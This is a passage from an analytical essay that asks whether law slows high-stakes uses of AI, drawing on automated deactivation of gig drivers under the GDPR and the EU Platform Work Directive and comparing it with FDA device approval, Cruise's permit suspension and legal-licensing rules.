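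This doesn't show that Uber chose the American label to avoid a rule. Both versions describe a pattern of very slow deliveries as "time-on-trip fraud", so Uber uses the word "fraud" in Europe too. But the difference shows how much the category depends on Uber's wording. From 2027, Uber's Maryland policy will allow it to block a driver immediately for "serious misconduct", defined as conduct that Uber itself "deems" dangerous, fraudulent, discriminatory or otherwise threatening enough. The policy's examples include fraud only if it is "willful or knowing", which should protect drivers who make honest mistakes if somebody checks what they intended.

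Under the Directive, calling something fraud wouldn't remove the need for a human decision.

A platform can contract with a delivery company that hires the couriers. If the platform's software gives a courier a bad score and the delivery company dismisses her, each company can say the other was responsible. Such arrangements are common. Uber's privacy notice mentions drivers who work through partner transport companies, and Uber Eats turned to subcontracted delivery companies in Spain after the 2021 law on riders' employment status. That law mainly concerned employment, however, and it remains only a possibility that platforms use subcontractors to avoid rules requiring human decisions.

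The SCHUFA ruling fits this arrangement better than it fits a platform's own reviewers, because the platform, the delivery company and the worker are three separate parties. If the delivery company dismisses almost everyone with a low score, the score itself could count as the platform's automated decision. Article 3 of the Directive also requires member states to give people who work through intermediaries the same protection as those who contract directly with the platform, where appropriate by making both companies liable.

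How well this works will depend on each country's law. According to The Legal 500, Poland's draft would apply the presumption of employment to whichever company controls the worker, including an intermediary. That would help a courier identify her employer. It wouldn't by itself establish which company had to have an employee review her case before she was blocked, and a subcontractor might lack the trip data needed to judge it.

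A platform can avoid a country's rules on human decisions by leaving. Deliveroo left Spain in November 2021, a few months after the employment law took effect, although it said the reason was the cost of becoming a market leader there. A rule on human review is much less likely to drive a company out. Employing couriers changes the cost of every hour they work, whereas a 15-minute check at €30 an hour costs €7.50 and is needed only when the software flags someone. The checks alone would justify leaving only if a platform lost far more than that to fraud while cases waited for a reviewer, and it could publish its figures to support that claim.

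## How much can gig work tell us about other high-stakes uses of AI?

The record from gig work is a fairly good guide to other companies that use their own software on people who have little say in it, such as lenders, insurers and large employers. It is a poor guide to medicine or self-driving cars, where a company usually needs permission before it can start. Platforms also have several unusual features, some of which make the law look weaker than it is elsewhere and others stronger.

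### Why platforms may make law look too weak

A system that is already running is harder to restrict than one that has not been adopted. Uber was blocking accounts automatically when the GDPR took effect, so to comply it had to change a working process and pay people to do what software had done for almost nothing. A hospital that has never let software discharge patients can comply with a similar rule without changing how it works.

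However, Europe already had a rule on automated decisions when platforms were growing there. A 1995 directive, which the GDPR later replaced, gave people a right not to be subject to certain significant decisions based only on automated processing, and it mentioned performance at work as an example. The directive was still in force when Uber came to Europe in 2011, though its rule was weaker than the GDPR's and few people relied on it in court.

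The platforms didn't need anyone's approval for their software. Chicago requires a licence for drivers but not for the programs that flag them. Regulators therefore tend to hear about a faulty system only after it has harmed someone who knows how to complain.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, point out that AI is entering a world that is already highly regulated. Banks are more heavily regulated than delivery apps. A firm that let software dismiss its employees would also have to comply with ordinary dismissal law and, in some countries, consult a works council. These older rules slow automation even though they don't refer to it. Platforms avoid many of them by treating their workers as self-employed.

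The workers also have little bargaining power. A hospital may have to give up a new tool if its surgeons refuse to use it, but if a courier logs off because they dislike the app, another courier will deliver the meal.

For the same reason, a mistaken removal can cost the company very little. Suppose a wrongful three-day block costs a platform €5 in commission, because other couriers take nearly all of the blocked courier's orders. A €7.50 check would lose money even if every flag were wrong. Now suppose a wrong test result costs a hospital €50,000 in compensation. A €7.50 check that caught every mistake would pay for itself if at least one result in about 6,700 were wrong. These figures are invented, and permanently losing a good courier would cost the platform more than €5. But the example shows why the hospital might check results without any rule on human review, while the platform might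 need a rule and a credible threat of enforcement.

### Why platforms may make law look too strong

Many of the platforms' systems are simple. A judge can understand a rule that removes couriers whose approval falls below 85%, and Uber could describe one of its fraud rules as the ratio of cancellation fees to completed rides. It would be much harder to explain why a large neural network rejected a loan application. A company also loses less when it has to drop a simple threshold than a model that took years to build.

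Gig work also has a more explicit legal mandate than most other consequential uses of AI. The Directive specifically requires a human to decide on account suspensions.

Regulators can also find the decision-maker easily, because one company owns the software, runs it and blocks the account. They would have a harder time finding a doctor who privately asks a chatbot about a patient. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a detailed criticism of the normal-technology view, argues that such use has "mostly bypassed institutions". The group, which expects AI to advance very fast, cites a study in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

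Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys presumably asked different questions of different doctors, and both are too old to describe use in late 2026. The sixfold gap between them still suggests that nobody was measuring private use well, and a hospital regulator would struggle to slow use that the hospital could not count.

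Finally, the drivers had help that most people don't have. A union, a campaign group and a human rights organisation supported them, and one authority could investigate a company's conduct across Europe. Drivers also talk to one another, so they can notice a pattern of blocks. Somebody whose insurance quote is too high has no colleagues with the same problem, and may never suspect a software error.

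The features that matter most vary a good deal between uses:

| Use | Permission before use? | Can the affected person tell? | How well the gig evidence carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit or insurance scoring | Usually not for the software itself | Often only that the answer was no | Well, but complaints are probably rarer |
| Filtering job applicants | Usually not | Rarely | Well, but complaints are probably rarer |
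| Medical screening device | Often | Sometimes, after a later diagnosis | Poorly |
| Driverless taxi | Usually | Yes, after a crash | Poorly |
| A doctor's private use of a chatbot | No | Hardly ever | Poorly, because no company runs the process |

### Permission before use and remedies afterwards

The medical device IDx-DR shows what a rule can do when it applies before anyone uses the product. The program examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Before it could go on sale in the United States, its maker tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. It correctly identified 87.4% of the patients who had more than mild disease and 89.5% of those who didn't. The FDA allowed it onto the market in April 2018 for adults not already diagnosed with retinopathy.

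A clinic can use those rates to estimate how many mistakes the program will make. If 200 of its next 1,000 patients have the disease, the program will miss about 25 of them and wrongly refer about 84 healthy people. No driver, court or regulator has published comparable figures for the fraud software Uber was using in the same year.

IDx-DR was the first device the FDA authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. The FDA waited until the maker had evidence that the device worked, then allowed full automation. The Directive, by contrast, lets a platform start using fraud software without showing how accurate it is, but requires a person to make every decision to block someone.

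Prior approval also has gaps. The FDA clears many AI devices because they are similar enough to an older device, often without a new trial on patients. The Epic sepsis tool, the main example of a safety problem in the passage about speed limits, reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance.

Requiring a permit can also let regulators act much faster after something goes wrong. In October 2023 a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended the company's driverless permits 22 days later. According to the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, losing the permits was a big part of why Cruise fell behind its competitor Waymo. The Dutch authority, which had no permit to withdraw in the meantime, needed more than five years to fine Uber.

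Both laws that the essay names as speed limits apply at least partly before a system is used. The EU AI Act covers some platform software, since its list of high-risk systems includes AI used to allocate tasks or end work contracts. But companies will mostly check such systems themselves, and the Act's definition of AI leaves out rules written entirely by people, so it would not cover a plain rating threshold. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

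But the Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends a different kind of rule. It uses four approaches from the scholars Marchant and Stevens: risk analysis and precaution, which come before any harm, and liability and resilience, which mostly deal with harm after it happens. It agrees with them that the first two are "poorly suited to AI" because the risks are hard to determine in advance.

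These positions are compatible, since a regulator may be able to test one device for one disease but not foresee everything people will do with a general chatbot. Still, the essay's evidence that law slows AI comes mostly from requirements that must be met before a system is used, while its advice relies more on dealing with harm as it appears. The GDPR's rights to human review and compensation are closer to the advice, because people exercise them after a decision. Weak results on gig platforms therefore don't show that the FDA fails to slow medical AI, and even if the FDA does slow it, that wouldn't show that rights exercised afterwards slow anything.

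### What the authors and their critics have since written about regulation

*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) gives the clearest later example of law limiting how fast AI is adopted. American states forbid people without a law licence from applying legal knowledge to somebody's particular case, and in some states doing so is a serious crime. Lawyers disagree about whether an AI tool that does this would break the same rules.

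Upsolve, a non-profit, wanted to help New Yorkers who were being sued over debts. More than 70% of defendants in such cases lose because they never respond, although responding in New York mostly means ticking boxes on a form. Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form and asked a court to protect them from prosecution. A federal judge agreed, but an appeals court overturned the order because the judge had applied the wrong constitutional test. No AI was involved, but a chatbot that explained the same form could raise the same legal problem.

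This rule can stop a service before it starts, which the GDPR did not do to automatic suspensions in 2018. Stopping services early also has a drawback, because some of the people who lose by default might have won with a little help. Curl and colleagues count the licensing rules among the barriers that keep better AI from making legal help cheaper, and they want the profession to reform them.

Even here, enforcement often came late. LegalZoom, which automates legal documents, was sued in Missouri in 2011 and agreed to pay its customers and change its business model. It accepted conditions in North Carolina in 2015, and faced new lawsuits in California in 2017 and New Jersey in 2024. It kept operating throughout, much as Uber did. These rules limit who may offer legal help more than they limit how much of the work software does. Lawyers can use AI freely under them, and the AI Futures Project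 cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using it rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

The AI Futures Project objects more generally that Narayanan and Kapoor look at cautious organisations such as hospitals, while the most aggressive adopters will determine the speed of adoption. Gig platforms fit the description of aggressive adopters well. Narayanan and Kapoor answer claims about rapid adoption by separating deployment from diffusion. Hundreds of millions of people may have access to a new feature, but few may use it, and using it well takes time to learn. They report that almost a year after the first "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day.

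That answer works for chatbots but hardly at all for deactivation. Drivers don't choose to use the fraud software or learn how it works. Once Uber installs it, every driver in the country is subject to it, so deployment and diffusion are almost the same event. The same is true when a bank changes its credit model. The distinction between deployment and diffusion is therefore least reassuring for systems that an organisation applies to other people.

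In their May 2026 reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that they distrust "extraordinary" interventions. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it anticipates harm that nobody has demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The human-decision rule is ordinary by all three standards, because legislators passed it in the usual way after platforms had harmed workers, and it restricts the companies that do the blocking. It is therefore a fair test of the kind of governance they want.

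Extraordinary measures can work much faster. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. So a state can stop an AI product quickly if it has a suitable power and wants to use it. But the government lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations, and Ramzanali and Lenhart criticise stretching laws written for other purposes.

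The law professor Paul Ohm is more sympathetic to the normal-technology view. In *The New "Normal"*, a review for Jotwell in June 2026, he approves of putting the burden of proof on those who say that AI will be unlike every earlier technology. But he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor rely too much on resilience and give too little attention to the power of the companies. Gig work gives this criticism some support, because companies have tried to shape the rules that govern them, and rules made that way may not restrict them much. Wolt asked Estonia's government for exemptions while workers' representatives seemed to be absent, and Uber was the lead backer of the campaign for the California measure that now governs its drivers.

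Evidence about what happens to couriers' accounts can't settle other criticisms. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology they adopt. If so, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about every court and regulator and still underestimate AI.

### Is a late fine a form of adaptation?

A defender of the view can reply that regulation usually comes after harm, and that institutions normally adapt late. The essay already describes a "pacing problem", in which traditional governance can't keep up with technology, and calls the slow pace of regulation a problem even if AI spreads no faster than it does now. On this reading, the Uber fine fits the expected pattern, since a company did something harmful, people complained, and a regulator eventually punished it.

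Some legal scholars go further and think it is good for law to come late. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defends "doing less", arguing that nobody can forecast technology reliably, that early laws have hidden costs, and that judges should develop the law gradually as cases come up. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did something like this when it worked out what Uber had to show about its reviewers. But it could do so only because it had Article 22, which legislators had written years earlier. The American judges in the deactivation cases had no such article, so they considered contracts and promised appeals instead.

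General wording also kept the law useful despite the delay. If a platform replaces its fraud model every year, a ruling six years after a complaint concerns a model that is six versions out of date. The ruling would be almost useless if the law had regulated that particular model, but Article 22 applies to the decision whatever software produced it.

The reply is partly persuasive, but "adaptation" should mean more than a late response. If institutions are adapting, later cases should go faster or the harm should shrink. The little evidence on speed is discouraging, because Italy's authority took longer over its second Foodinho case than its first. However, two cases are far too few to show a trend, and the second inquiry was different. The next large complaint about automatic suspensions will be a better test. The authorities have now decided that a temporary block can be serious enough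 for Article 22, so unless the courts reject that, the next case should take much less than six years.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that institutions will have to "react nimbly to unforeseeable impacts". Six years is too slow to meet that fairly high standard, especially because this impact was foreseeable, as the 1995 directive had anticipated decisions of this type.

### Does the claim rule anything out?

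The opposite complaint is that the view that institutions slow high-stakes AI fits too many outcomes. Platforms automated the removal of workers first and paid fines later, which supporters of the view can call adaptation. If the platforms had waited for approval before automating, supporters could have called that slow diffusion.

Evidence supports a theory only to the extent that the evidence was more likely if the theory is right than if it is wrong. Suppose somebody thinks the view has a 50% chance of being right, and that late fines were 80% likely either way. Seeing the fines should leave her estimate at 50%. If she instead saw an outcome that was 60% likely if the view is right and 30% likely if it is wrong, her estimate should rise to about 67%.

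Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede the point, calling their thesis "a very weak claim" that many readers find almost tautological. They say it is worth stating because people who expect superintelligence reject it. A forum post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, raises the concern that the view may allow for AI that replaces people in much of what they do within a few decades, which would make "normal" the wrong word.

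But the passage about consequential tasks is more specific than the thesis as a whole. It predicts that slow diffusion will remain the norm in those tasks, so rapid adoption of AI in one of them would count against it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also lists the adoption rate of new applications as something to keep tracking.

It is harder to say whether the view's defenders would accept deactivation as such a task. They could reasonably say that a rating threshold isn't AI, but then the view gives no reassurance about simple software that does the same harm. Or they could say that platforms automated these decisions long ago, so this isn't new diffusion. That is probably their best answer, and it would make new kinds of removal software a better test of the view than old ones.

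A useful prediction would give a number in advance. One such prediction is that in countries that apply the Directive's human-decision rule, fewer than 10% of account blocks in 2028 will take effect before an employee has opened the file. Someone who thinks law has little effect on platforms would expect a much higher figure, and researchers could check company logs to see who was right.

### Other reasons why a company might hold back

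Where platforms have shown restraint, law is only one possible cause.

Companies may use human reviewers because the software isn't good enough. A fraud detector that blocks too many honest drivers is bad for business, which could explain the human reviewers Uber says it uses in Illinois. Unreliable software is a weaker explanation for why Uber leaves out its automated photo check in Europe, because the company uses that check elsewhere, unless it works worse on European faces or photographs.

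Publicity matters in individual cases. Without any new law, Uber reinstated several Chicago drivers after a television station sent it their documents. In Europe, the effects of publicity and law are hard to separate because the lawsuits themselves made the news. It could help to compare companies that faced an unreported investigation with companies that had bad press but no investigation, but nobody seems to have done this for platforms.

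Reviewers' wages discourage companies from using human review, but the cost of recruiting new drivers can encourage it. If cost is the main influence on how much human review companies use, they should use more reviewers where drivers are scarce, whatever the local law. We would have good evidence for this explanation if a platform reviewed cases carefully in a city with a shortage of couriers but carelessly in a city with a surplus and the same law.

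Liability is an alternative to regulation as an explanation for slow adoption, but it is also a legal constraint. Narayanan and Kapoor list malpractice suits among the things that stop doctors from handing decisions to a chatbot. A patient harmed by bad advice can sue the doctor who passed it on, so the doctor has a reason to check the advice first.

Liability often gives a ride-hailing company a reason to act quickly on thin evidence rather than wait for more, because a passenger whom a driver has assaulted can usually claim far more from the company than a wrongly removed driver can. Whether the lesson of gig work applies to another field depends partly on who can sue there, and whether they would sue over decisions made too quickly or too slowly.
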